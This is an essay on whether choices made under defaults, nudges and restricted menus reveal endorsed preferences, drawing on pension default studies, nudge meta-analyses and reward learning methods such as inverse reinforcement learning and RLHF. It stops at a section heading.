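# Do choices made in steered environments reveal preferences people would endorse?

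## How choices become a reward, and three meanings of preference

Revealed preference is the ranking of options that an observer infers from what a person chooses. Economists have worked with the idea since the 1930s, and much of artificial intelligence now depends on it. Builders of recommender systems, route planners and chat assistants infer what people want partly from what they choose. But the setting influences the choice. For example, a form may come with a box already ticked, or a video feed may offer ten clips out of millions. The ranking inferred from such choices may not be one the person would accept after thinking it over.

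A company enrols a new employee in its pension plan on her first day, and part of her pay goes into a fund each month. She can leave the plan by sending in a form, but five years later she has not sent it. A system that learns from her record has data from sixty paydays on which she stayed in the plan when she could have left. What can it infer about what she wants?

The same record fits several explanations. She may prefer saving to having the cash. She may never have opened the letter that mentioned the form, or she may have read it, meant to leave, and put it in a drawer. She may have taken the company's arrangement as advice from people who understand pensions. Or she may have cared nothing for saving at the start but come to care about it after five years of watching the balance grow.

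In *The Power of Suggestion*, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea compared saving at a large American corporation before and after it began enrolling employees in its retirement plan automatically instead of asking them to sign up. Employees' saving changed dramatically, even though the plan's economic terms stayed the same.

### From choices to a ranking

Revealed preference began as an attempt to do without psychology. Earlier economists had explained purchases by the pleasure buyers expected from them, which nobody could measure. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson suggested defining preference through choice alone, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). In the simplest version of the method, x is at least as good as y for a person if that person chooses x from some menu (a set of available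 options) containing both.

This gives a usable ranking only if the person's choices are consistent, and the usual standard for consistency is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, if a person chooses x when y is available, they must never choose y but not x from a menu that contains both. For example, someone who picks fund A from a list of A and B may switch to C when C is added, but must not switch to B. The axiom tests only consistency, so a person can satisfy it while consistently choosing things that harm them.

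Sensible people also violate the axiom. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a visitor chooses to stay at a friend's house for tea rather than go home. On the next visit, the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the visitor goes home. Adding cocaine to the options reverses the visitor's choice between tea and home, which violates the axiom, but only because the visitor learned something about the friend from the offer.

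If the same employee were under the older kind of plan, where she would have to sign up, and again did nothing, she would be out of the plan, even though her options were the same. The two records together violate the weak axiom, unless an economist is willing to call her indifferent, but neither violates it alone. If a system has records of her only under automatic enrolment, her sixty choices will look consistent because the same default applied every month.

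Most economists did not follow Samuelson in giving up mental states, and the usual reading today is that preferences are psychological rankings which choices give evidence about. The behavioural reading still has defenders. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, argues that it survives the standard objections, but accepts that the theorist must allow a limited amount of psychology when describing a person's options. That is a large concession for the pension case, because "stay in the plan" and "leave the letter unopened" can describe the same inaction but point to quite different preferences.

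### From a ranking to a number

A ranking of a few past options does little to help a machine act in new situations, so machine learning researchers look for a reward function, a numerical score over outcomes that a system can try to maximise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies the score and the system learns by trial and error how to raise it. This works for chess, where a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, but it works badly for scrambling an egg, because nobody can write down the score.

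Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers the reward function from observed behaviour. The researcher first specifies the situations a person can be in, the actions open in each, and the chances that an action leads from one situation to another. The program then tries a reward function, computes how someone maximising it would act, compares the result with the observed behaviour, and adjusts the function until the two match as closely as possible. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*) is from Google Maps. Its developers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

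Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the usual reasons for inferring a reward function instead of copying what people do. A copy cannot outperform the people it imitates, and it works poorly in new environments. The second reason also places a demand on the reward function. If it is to work in new environments, it should describe the person rather than the environment in which they chose.

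Preference learning starts from people's comparisons or ratings of options. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chat assistants, an annotator reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. A program fits a reward function to many thousands of these choices, and the developers then train the assistant to score well on it. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the technique, Lambert explains that it is appealing because people can say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves. Lambert also notes that the final single number reflects the annotator's psychology, the interface, and whatever the framing of the comparison encouraged.

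Recommender systems usually learn from what users do, not from annotators. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) observes that many papers in the field equate the item a user is most likely to engage with and the item the user finds most rewarding. Platforms could ask people for ratings instead, but *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reports that developers have widely dropped ratings because they were worse at predicting behaviour. That is a fair reason if the aim is to predict behaviour.

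All these methods need a rule connecting reward to choice, and it has to allow for the fact that people do not choose the same thing every time. This rule is the choice model. The standard one goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality in machine learning and multinomial logit in economics:

Pr(a) = exp(βr(a)) / Σ exp(βr(b))

Pr(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, and r(a) is the reward of that option. The exponential function, exp, turns any reward into a positive number. The sum in the denominator runs over every option b on the menu, so that the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter, β, is a number from zero upwards that sets how closely choice follows reward. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the person becomes more likely to pick the option with the highest reward. When an action has later consequences, the total reward that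 the person can expect after taking it replaces r(a).

Suppose a person faces two options many times and picks a on 73 per cent of occasions and b on 27 per cent. Dividing the formula for a by the formula for b makes the denominators cancel, which leaves

Pr(a) / Pr(b) = exp(β(r(a) − r(b)))

and, after taking natural logarithms,

r(a) − r(b) = (1/β) × ln(Pr(a) / Pr(b)).

With β = 1, a 73 to 27 split gives a reward difference of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. Most developers score pairs of chatbot answers with the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which is the same formula with two options and β = 1. An answer that wins 73 per cent of its comparisons with a rival therefore scores about one point higher.

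As Rawat and Rust stress, choice data identify only the difference between the two rewards. Adding ten to both would not change any choice. The estimated size of the difference also depends on β, which the researcher has to assume. A 73 to 27 split gives a difference of about 0.5 if β = 2 and about 2 if β = 0.5, so the more carefully a researcher thinks people choose, the weaker the preference they will infer from the same split.

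The pension example can be worked through with invented numbers. At one company, which enrols everybody by default, 73 of 100 employees stay in. At another, which leaves everybody out until they sign up, 27 of 100 join. The staff and the plans are alike. With β = 1, the formula values being in the plan about one point more than being out at the first company, and about one point less at the second. The formula has no term for the default, so the default's effect is counted as part of r.

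β does not correct for this, because the formula treats departures from the best option as random and rarer as the stakes rise, whereas a default pushes everybody the same way. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that developers typically hold β fixed, which amounts to assuming that annotators' deviations are uniform random noise and not systematic bias. More data will average out random noise but will only make a learner more confident about a bias.

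Researchers also disagree somewhat about how to interpret the 27 per cent. Machine learning researchers usually treat these choices as mistakes. In the econometric tradition that Rawat and Rust survey, every choice is the best one given circumstances that the person can see and the researcher cannot, such as a debt that makes cash more useful this month. The formula and the estimates are the same under both interpretations, so researchers cannot use them to determine whether an employee who left the plan made a mistake or had a good reason.

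The standard model is also demanding because, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes, a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to estimate the value of every action exactly. Such a person would know exactly what each pension fund is worth and err only when picking one, but few people know this much. The model also returns a number where there may be no preference to measure. It treats a 50 to 50 split as indifference, with a reward difference of zero, but a person who cannot compare the two options might produce the same split.

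A good fit does not show that the reward is right either. According to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), a misspecified model can bias the estimated rewards. Rawat and Rust point out that when choices have later consequences, a researcher can reproduce people's behaviour perfectly by setting the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of how often people take it, without learning what they were after. The error becomes visible only when the environment changes and people stop behaving as the reward predicts.

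### Revealed, stated and endorsed preference

So far, "preference" has mostly meant a ranking that someone else infers from a person's choices. The word has at least two other meanings, and whether a learned reward is any good depends on which meaning it should match.

A *revealed preference* is the ranking of options inferred from what a person chooses. A *stated preference* is the ranking a person gives when asked. An *endorsed preference* is the ranking a person would stand by after informed reflection. The first two are based on recorded choices or answers, but the third is partly hypothetical, and philosophers dispute which conditions count as reflection. Richard Arneson, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires thorough deliberation, full relevant information, a calm mood and no errors of reasoning, whereas *Constructive Alignment* (2026) bases endorsement on whether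 a person looking back later still supports the way things went.

A smoker who buys a packet of cigarettes every morning has a strong revealed preference for cigarettes over no cigarettes. But he says "I want to quit", which reverses that order. He might still want to quit after a quiet week to think and honest accounts of what smoking does to his lungs and what withdrawal is like. In that case his purchases have been misleading, and a system that learned from them would be wrong about him in a way he would resent.

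But he may not hold to it. He might conclude that he enjoys smoking, knows the risk and accepts it, and that he talked about quitting because his colleagues expected him to. In that case, his purchases were the better guide and his statement was misleading. He might also settle on something that neither his purchases nor his statement suggested, such as smoking only at weekends. His receipts and his statement are the same in all three cases.

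What people say they want may differ from what they would endorse, even though talking resembles reflecting. Franklin and colleagues note that people do not always report their preferences honestly and that the wording of a question can influence the answer. People may also struggle to put what they want into words. In an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants conveyed their preferences to an AI more effectively through choices than through written instructions, and many did not recognise which method served them better. Sometimes people may have no settled preference to report. According to *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), preferences in unfamiliar situations form during reflection and rarely exist beforehand.

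### Steered environments

A steered environment is one in which something other than the worth of the options moves choices in a predictable direction, whether or not anyone intends it. A frame is a feature of how options are presented that can change which one a person chooses but not which one they prefer. If employees are more likely to join a savings plan when a letter describes the contribution as a few pounds a day than when it gives the yearly total, the wording is a frame. A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing. A nudge is a change in presentation that predictably alters choices without removing options or changing incentives much. A standard example is a company's switch to automatic enrolment. Menus can also steer choices, such as when a company lists four funds and leaves out a fifth that many employees would have chosen.

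Steering is not bad by definition, and some of it is unavoidable. If an employee never returns the form for a savings plan, the company has to either enroll her or leave her out, and either choice is a default. A page of funds has to list one of them first. Steering can bring people closer to what they would endorse. An employee who always meant to save but never got round to it may be glad, at sixty, that the company enrolled her automatically. Steering can also work against people. Franklin and colleagues use the economist Richard Thaler's word "sludge" for arrangements that serve the designer at the person's expense, often by making the better option slow or needlessly complicated. A subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel would qualify.

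Benign and malicious defaults pose the same difficulty for a learner, because both make a person's choice weaker evidence of what they want than it appears to be. An employer may help its staff greatly by enrolling them by default, but their staying enrolled is still little evidence of whether they wanted to be.

### Five premises

To infer "on reflection, she would stand by staying in the plan" from "she stayed in it", a learner needs something like the following.

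1. Presentation did not decide the choice.
2. The learner knows which options the person weighed.
3. The learner's choice model is right.
4. The environment did not create the preference.
5. The person would stand by the preference on reflection.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. Presentation decided the employee's choice if she would have stayed out of a plan that did not enroll her automatically. Alternatively, she might have joined under any arrangement but never noticed the cheaper fund on page nine of the booklet. A learner that treats that fund as an option she rejected will then wrongly infer that she dislikes it. To avoid this error, the learner needs her consideration set, the options on the menu that she notices and weighs, but the record seldom includes it.

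Even if the learner has correct information about what she weighed, it still needs a correct account of how her preferences lead to her choices. If she puts off every financial decision, or badly overestimates the penalty for leaving, a model that allows only for random mistakes will infer the wrong preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann call the mapping from a person's reward function to their behaviour a planner, and they argue that behaviour alone is not enough to separate the planner from the reward function.

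The remaining premises concern preferences that the learner has inferred correctly. Five years of deductions may have given the employee a taste for saving that she did not have when she arrived. Franklin and colleagues stress that preferences and behaviour influence each other, since behaviour often comes first and the preference develops from it. Even without steering, a person may not endorse a preference on reflection. The smoker might truly prefer the cigarette each morning, with every alternative in view, and still reject that preference when he thinks about his life as a whole.

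When a premise fails, the conclusion loses its support but may still be true. If the default decided the employee's choice, she may still endorse saving, and many people in her position probably do. But the learner can no longer infer that from her choice and needs another kind of evidence.

The premises are not fully independent either. The requirement that presentation played no part is needed because the standard choice model has no term for presentation. A learner whose model included the default's effect on choices could drop that requirement, but the model would then also have to get the size of that effect right.

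The hardest case is a preference that the environment created and the person endorses. If a reluctant saver becomes a contented one, nothing has obviously gone wrong. Education also shapes preferences, and few people disown a love of music because their parents paid for the lessons. The origin of a preference might not matter if the person endorses it after fair reflection, but the environment may have shaped the reflection too. Someone who has spent years inside a feed, a workplace or a habit will judge it partly by standards picked up there, and can endorse a preference because the same environment produced both the preference and the standards.

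## How defaults and nudges change what a choice shows

The first premise is that the way the options were presented did not determine the choice. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, give an example in which this premise fails. An internet company wants to use its customers' data to target advertising. Suppose 40 per cent of customers allow this when the company must ask permission (opt-in), and 65 per cent allow it when the company may go ahead unless they object (opt-out). Under both policies, customers can share their data or keep it private. The percentages are invented, though earlier research on online privacy suggests a shift in the same direction.

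With β = 1, the standard choice model gives these rewards for sharing, relative to not sharing:

Opt-in: ln(0.40/0.60) ≈ −0.41

Opt-out: ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ +0.62

A system that learns from the opt-in form will infer that customers generally prefer to keep their data private, while one that learns from the opt-out form will infer the opposite. The sign of the inferred reward depends on which default the form's designer chose, whatever the value of β.

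Mixing the two sets of records does not help much. If half the customers see each form, 52.5 per cent share and the estimated reward is 0.10. If four in five see the opt-out form, 60 per cent share and the estimated reward is 0.41. The estimate depends on how the company divided its customers between the forms, which has nothing to do with what they want.

A frame shifts choices without changing how good the options are. In Goldin and Reck's example, someone who picks hot chocolate over ice cream in winter but ice cream in summer shows no framing effect, because the season changes how good each one is. An extra form is a frame because it makes an option harder to get but no worse to have. Framing effects therefore do not imply that anybody is irrational. Whether the customers who follow the default are making a mistake, and what a learner should infer about them, depends on why they follow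 it.

### Why people keep the default

The simplest reason defaults change what a choice shows is that switching takes effort. Let v be the value to an employee of being in a pension plan rather than out of it, and let c be the cost of switching, both measured in dollars. Under automatic enrolment, she leaves only if v is below −c. If she has to sign up, she joins only if v is above c. Staying in the plan after automatic enrolment therefore shows only that v is at least −c, not that she prefers the plan, which would require v to be above zero.

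In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane (2025) used data from over 100 American plans and a British panel to estimate c, the cost of switching, at about $250. Earlier studies had put it in the thousands. Choukhmane's estimate is lower because it accounts for people's ability to make up for not contributing now by contributing more later, which means they lose less by not acting than it seems. If a plan is $100 worse for an employee than no plan, but leaving would cost her $250 in time and trouble, she makes no mistake by staying. A learner should infer a range of possible values from her inaction, with a wider range where switching is harder.

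Effort cannot be the whole explanation, because defaults also work where switching is easy. Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter (2026), in *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, studied workers in German "mini-jobs", which at the time paid at most €450 a month. Until 2013 these workers had to opt in to pay into the public pension, and since then new starters have been enrolled unless they opt out. The form is one page long, there are no funds to choose between, and the employer contributes the same amount either way. The change still raised enrolment in the first month of a job by 23 percentage points, from about 6 per cent. Bucher-Koenen and colleagues argue that this leaves inattention as the main explanation. About a quarter of the workers were wrong about whether they were enrolled, and the default's effect on them was almost twice as large as its effect on the rest.

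A worker who does not know she is in the plan has not chosen it, so a learner should infer almost nothing about her preference from her contributions. Ignoring a form can be sensible when little is at stake, since nobody has time to read everything, but missing this one was probably a mistake for many of the 51 per cent of these workers who were short of cash. A low-return pension was a doubtful use of €17.50 a month for them, yet they were not significantly more likely than the others to opt out.

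Procrastinators know about the form and mean to send it. Suppose an employee loses 10 units through the effort of signing up for a plan and 1 unit for each day she stays outside it, and she gives anything after today half its proper weight. Sending the form today means a loss of 10. Sending it tomorrow means a loss of 11, which she counts as 5.5, so she puts it off, and tomorrow she will face the same comparison. After a month she has lost 30 units to avoid a loss of 10. She has made a mistake by her own standards, because every day she wanted the form to go in soon. A learner that interprets her inaction as a preference for staying out will infer the opposite of what she wants.

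In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Default enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50 per cent matching contribution would have. After further experiments to separate the possible causes, they attributed the effect largely to present bias, the extra weight people give to today, and to the mental effort of thinking through different savings scenarios. Avoiding that effort may be quite reasonable, so the 40-point increase probably includes both mistakes and sensible choices.

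Some people follow a default because they take it as advice. A new employee may assume that her company enrols everyone because the plan suits most of them. If so, following the default is no more a mistake than taking a doctor's recommendation. Her choice shows that she trusts the company and has no strong reason to disagree, but not that she would stay enrolled if she learned that the company had picked the default to save itself paperwork. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. The problem is worse when a system that learns people's preferences from their choices also sets the defaults. If it ticks the boxes it predicts people will want, and then treats every box they leave ticked as confirmation, it is partly measuring their trust in the system.

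The default can also act as a reference point, so that people see the alternatives as gains and losses from it. Suppose a customer values better-targeted offers at 4 and privacy at 3, and weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. If sharing is the default, switching gains her 3 and costs her 8. If privacy is the default, switching gains her 4 and costs her 6. She keeps the default both times, although without the extra weight on losses she would share under either form. If she would go on feeling the loss, that weight is arguably part of what she wants. If the feeling lasts only while the form is on her screen, it is an error, and this seems more likely for a box that somebody else ticked a moment ago. A learner should infer only that neither option is much better for her than the other. (If years of sharing made her care less about privacy, the default would have changed the preference itself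 and would no longer be just a frame.)

Researchers have little direct evidence on how common each mechanism is. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how much defaults relied on advice, ease and the reference point in 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out. Defaults had larger effects where the coders saw more advice or a stronger reference point, but ease made no difference. These ratings are rough, and the reference-point result weakened in a robustness check. Few of the experiments made switching hard enough to test ease properly.

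*The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) found in four experiments and a small meta-analysis that defaults had a larger effect when people had to choose quickly, and a trivial effect or none when they had longer. This pattern is best explained by effort and inattention rather than trust in the designer, since more time gives people no reason to trust the designer less. A record of how long someone looked at a form would therefore help a learner judge what their choice shows.

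### Nudges that inform and nudges that show what others do

Nutrition labels and clearer fee disclosures also shift choices, but they can do so by giving people accurate information about the options. If a shopper puts a yoghurt back after seeing how much sugar it contains, that choice is better evidence of what the shopper wants than the earlier decision to pick it up. A learner that dismissed every nudged choice would lose this evidence.

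The line between informing and framing is not always clear, though. Goldin (2015), in *Which Way To Nudge?*, cites a medical study in which more patients chose a treatment described as having a 90 per cent survival rate than one described as having a 10 per cent death rate. Both descriptions accurately state the same fact, so at least one must have led some patients away from the choice they would make if they considered both.

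Messages about what other people do are harder to classify. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial with more than 600,000 American households, in which letters comparing each household's energy use with its neighbours' cut consumption by about 2 per cent. One household may have learned from the letter that it was wasting electricity, and so made a better-informed choice. Another may have cut back because it disliked looking worse than its neighbours. In that case, the choice shows something about its wish to fit in, and a learner should not expect the saving to continue once the letters stop.

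Some researchers think nudges mainly affect people who already favour the nudged option. *When in Doubt, Follow the Crowd?*, a study of messages about other people's behaviour, notes that the few earlier studies of who responds to nudges suggest that it depends on people's existing attitudes. According to the review *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), what matters is whether people already wanted the option, not whether they decide automatically or deliberately, or are told about the nudge. If this is generally true, nudged choices are less misleading than the privacy example suggests. However, the German workers who stayed in the pension despite being short of money are a reason to doubt that this applies to defaults.

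### How large the effects are

Researchers usually report the size of these effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. For a yes-or-no choice that would otherwise split evenly, a d of 0.68 corresponds to a shift from 50 to about 81 per cent, and a d of 0.04 to a shift from 50 to 52 per cent. In the standard choice model with β = 1, the larger effect would add about 1.5 to the inferred reward and the smaller one 0.08.

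The larger figure is the average for defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues' 58 comparisons covered 73,675 people. In those with a yes-or-no outcome, making an option the default raised its uptake by 27 percentage points on average, so the 25 points in the privacy example are close to average. Results varied widely. Forty-six comparisons found a significant positive effect, ten found no significant effect, and two found that the default reduced uptake. Effects were larger for consumer choices, which makes it harder to learn preferences from shopping data.

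The evidence on nudges in general is more contested. Mertens and colleagues combined over 200 studies, and the corrected version of their paper gives an average effect size (d) of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) replied in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* that journals had mostly published the successes. Adjusting for this reduced the average to 0.04. For nudges that provide information, the average fell from 0.25 to zero. For changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, but with so much uncertainty that Maier and colleagues called the evidence undecided. Their reply is therefore stronger evidence against labels and messages than against defaults.

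A more recent reanalysis, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), questions what an average near zero means. In the published studies, 91 per cent of the effects are positive. Maier and colleagues' method assumes that true effects follow a bell curve. If its centre is near zero, there must be almost as many negative effects as positive ones, and researchers must have left most of the negative ones unpublished. But the data fit equally well if most nudges do very little, a few do a lot and hardly any backfire. Even on Maier and colleagues' model, the positive true effects average 0.26. Using a different method, Replication Index estimates that 72 per cent of the significant positive results would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly.

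Broader reviews also find that effects are small on average and vary widely. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) drew on 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and similar measures. Adjusting for publication bias reduced the average effect from 0.17 to 0.06, and much of the variation remained unexplained. After a similar adjustment, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) found no evidence that behavioural measures without incentives effectively mitigate climate change.

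The average effect of nudges matters less for a system that learns from people's choices than for a government deciding whether to fund nudges. If the system learns from one shop's checkout page, the bias in its data depends on how that page affects choices. When effects average near zero but vary widely between pages, the average indicates neither the size nor the direction of that bias. Measuring it would require an experiment on the page itself.

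Percentage points can also mislead about how much a default affects what a learner infers. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, give the participation rates behind Madrian and Shea's finding as 49 per cent without automatic enrolment and 86 per cent with it. The rise is 37 points, compared with 23 in Germany, but in the choice model both defaults add about 1.9 to the reward for being in the plan. In America, this raises the inferred reward from roughly zero to 1.8, so a learner would infer a strong preference where it would otherwise have inferred none. In Germany, the inferred reward rises from −2.8 to −0.9, so a learner would conclude under either default that most of these workers would rather be out. A default is most likely to reverse a conclusion when people are fairly evenly divided.

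Default effects on saving also shrink over the years. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, as early studies did, suggests that the policies raised saving by 2.6 per cent of income, but their full estimate is 0.6 per cent.

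The gap has several causes. Many employees who had to sign up did so later. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* reproduces data from one firm where participation among workers hired before automatic enrolment rose from about 25 per cent in the first month to about 80 per cent by the twentieth. At 21 firms that made automatic increases the default, only 43 per cent of employees accepted the first increase and 29 per cent the third. Other employees left their jobs before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and departing employees cashed out 42 per cent of their account balances.

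At a firm where four in five employees would have joined the plan within two years anyway, the default is less likely to explain why the employee is in the plan on her sixtieth payday than on her first. But a learner cannot tell this from her record, because it depends on what her colleagues did under the older rule. Time also does not always remove the default's influence. In Germany, the effect was still 16 percentage points after a year in the job, and most of the decline came from differences between the workers who stayed and those who left, not from people opting out late.

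The result also depends on which choices the learner records. The default seems to have a large effect if the learner records enrolment, but a small one if it records how much money people still have after changing jobs. Cashing out does not always show what employees want, because some withdrawals also result from a default. American law lets employers pay out balances below $1,000 unless the employee gives other instructions.

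### If every choice has a presentation

One could object that distrusting the choices made under one particular default seems arbitrary if every choice has to be presented in some way. Goldin calls decisions about choice architecture, the design features that affect what people choose, "inescapable".

The objection is right that a learner cannot find an unframed choice, and letting software choose does not provide one. Frey and Ethayarajh cite experiments in which AI agents were more susceptible than people to choice architecture designed for people. In their own study of more than six million Etsy listings, the text of listings written after ChatGPT's release was more useful for predicting whether an AI model would select them, while a parallel study with people found little or no change. Sellers may have changed their wording deliberately or just copied each other. In either case, a record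 of what an agent bought for someone may reflect wording that the person would hardly have noticed.

But it does not follow that all presentations are equally informative, and the privacy example shows why. Suppose that the default never pushes anyone in the opposite direction, and that people who would choose the same option under both forms prefer that option. Then out of every 100 customers, 40 share under either form, 35 refuse under either form, and 25 go along with the default. A customer who refuses when sharing is the default must be one of the 35, so she prefers privacy. A customer who shares under the same form could be one of the 40 or one of the 25, and there is a 38 per cent chance that she would have refused under the other form. The standard choice model gives both records equal weight. (With further assumptions, researchers can also use the two forms together to estimate what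 customers prefer overall.)

Defaults sometimes backfire. A customer might refuse an option because the pre-ticked box made her suspicious of the company, and in two of Jachimowicz and colleagues' 58 comparisons, the default made people less likely to choose the option. Such cases seem uncommon, though, and a choice against the default is usually better evidence of what someone prefers than a choice that follows it.

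When a default is harder to reject, keeping it shows less about a person's wishes and rejecting it shows more. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. Someone who goes to a notary to opt out has shown that they care a good deal, whereas someone who remains a donor under the stricter rule has shown very little about their wishes.

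Goldin also accepts that some presentations are more likely than others to reveal what people prefer, for instance because they are less confusing. White et al.'s results suggest that more time helps, and requiring an active choice at least prevents silence from counting as an answer. Many people's choices do not depend on the default. Bucher-Koenen and colleagues observed some German workers starting jobs under both rules, and 63 per cent of them stayed out of the pension each time, while only 17 per cent followed the default each time. But even with a clear form, no default and plenty of time, a choice can only show which of the listed options a person prefers.

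## What a choice shows when the menu is restricted

The second premise is that the learner knows which options the person weighed. Suppose an employee's record shows that she put her pension money into fund A. The standard choice model compares fund A with the other options the learner believes she had, and that belief may be wrong. The fund she wanted may not have been on the list, or she may have overlooked it. The list may also have changed what she thought of fund A, for instance if it showed that the company running fund A also offered a fund that looked like a scam.

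### Options that were missing

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of someone who can have an apple or a banana but really wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. If she takes the apple, a learner can infer that she prefers apples to bananas, but it learns nothing about mameys. It also does not learn how much she likes apples, because choices identify only the difference between two rewards. A "none of these" button would help to show whether she likes either fruit, though it would not reveal what she wanted instead. (People may also stop wanting what they cannot have, in which case the menu has changed the preference itself.)

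Chat assistants often learn from choices made from restricted menus, because language models usually write the answers that annotators compare. To find out what such menus leave out, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. The answers contrasted traditional or religious values with secular ones, or economic and physical security with self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country.

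The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. The models' English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. When a model wrote four separate answers to a request, on average only 15 per cent of these sets included a traditional answer, and 30 per cent included one that stressed security.

Zhang and colleagues also tested what a model can learn from choices made from such menus. They had an AI judge choose between answers according to one of these values, then trained models on its choices. When 21 models wrote the answers independently, training hardly improved how well the models expressed the judge's value. When a single model wrote four answers together, with an instruction to represent diverse values, the trained models beat the original models in around 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. The judge applied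 the same values in both cases, so the improvement came from the menus. Even with the instruction, about two in five menus had no traditional answer.

### Options that went unnoticed

An option can also be on the menu but outside the person's consideration set because she never noticed it. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy pack of peanuts because she has not noticed a cheaper, plainer pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Freedman and colleagues use the term "choice set misspecification" for this error, in which the learner is wrong about the options the person was choosing from.

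Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the shopper cares about contents, and values the plain pack at 3 and the flashy one at 1, or that she cares about packaging, and values them the other way round. With β = 1, and if she weighed both packs, the chance that she buys the flashy one is

Contents: exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(3)) ≈ 0.12

Packaging: exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(1)) ≈ 0.88

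When she buys the flashy pack, the robot's probability for the packaging hypothesis rises from 50 to 88 per cent. After three such trips, it is above 99 per cent. But if she noticed only the flashy pack, she would have bought it under either hypothesis, and a robot that accounts for this stays at 50 per cent. A robot that assigns a 50 per cent chance to her having missed the plain pack moves to 63 per cent after the first trip.

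Freedman and colleagues studied these errors with simulated people in four gridworlds, maps of 20 by 20 squares with lava on some squares and a goal in one corner. Reaching the goal earned 2 points, while entering lava or taking extra steps lost points. The simulated person demonstrated the best path among her options. A robot used the standard choice model to infer the reward from that path, then planned its own path. The researchers measured the robot's regret, the points it lost compared with a robot given the person's real options.

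The experiment included 24 trials for each of five classes of error. The classes depend on whether the person's options included the best path and how the robot's list of her options differed from the real one.

| Did her options include the best path? | What the robot's list contained | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of her options | 0.04 |
| Yes | All her options and some others | −0.04 |
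| Yes | Some of her options and some others | −0.001 |
| No | All her options and some others | 0.228 |
| No | Some of her options and some others | 2.059 |

The errors in the first two rows cancel out. If both lists contain the best path, the person demonstrates that path whichever list is hers. Swapping her list with the one the robot assumes then turns a robot that assumes too few options into one that assumes too many, and turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same path from either list and each mix-up is as likely as its reverse. The second condition is unlikely to hold for shoppers. A shop's database lists every product and shoppers overlook many of them, so a learner that relies on the database will nearly always assume too many options.

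The last row is the worst case because the person may pick the best of several bad options, and that pick may also be the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose an employee notices only two pension funds, with yearly fees of 1.5 and 2 per cent, and chooses the cheaper one. If a learner assumes she chose that fund over others charging 0.2 and 0.5 per cent, it will infer that she likes paying fees. In one gridworld example, the robot inferred that the person wanted to cross as much lava and take as many steps as possible. Median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did little harm, but regret reached 24.7 in one trial in this class.

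Freedman and colleagues also tried a more realistic error on a fifth map. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people might if they took "goal" to mean "end". She therefore overlooked a path that avoided the lava and demonstrated a long one through it. The robot assumed she had considered the lava-free path and rejected it. Its regret was 0.666, about a third of the reward for reaching the goal.

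Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot unsure which options a person had should assume there were many, since this makes the worst class of error less likely. But the robot in the peanut story went wrong by assuming too many. Assuming many options is safer if the robot also estimates how likely the person was to notice each one.

### Correcting for what people notice

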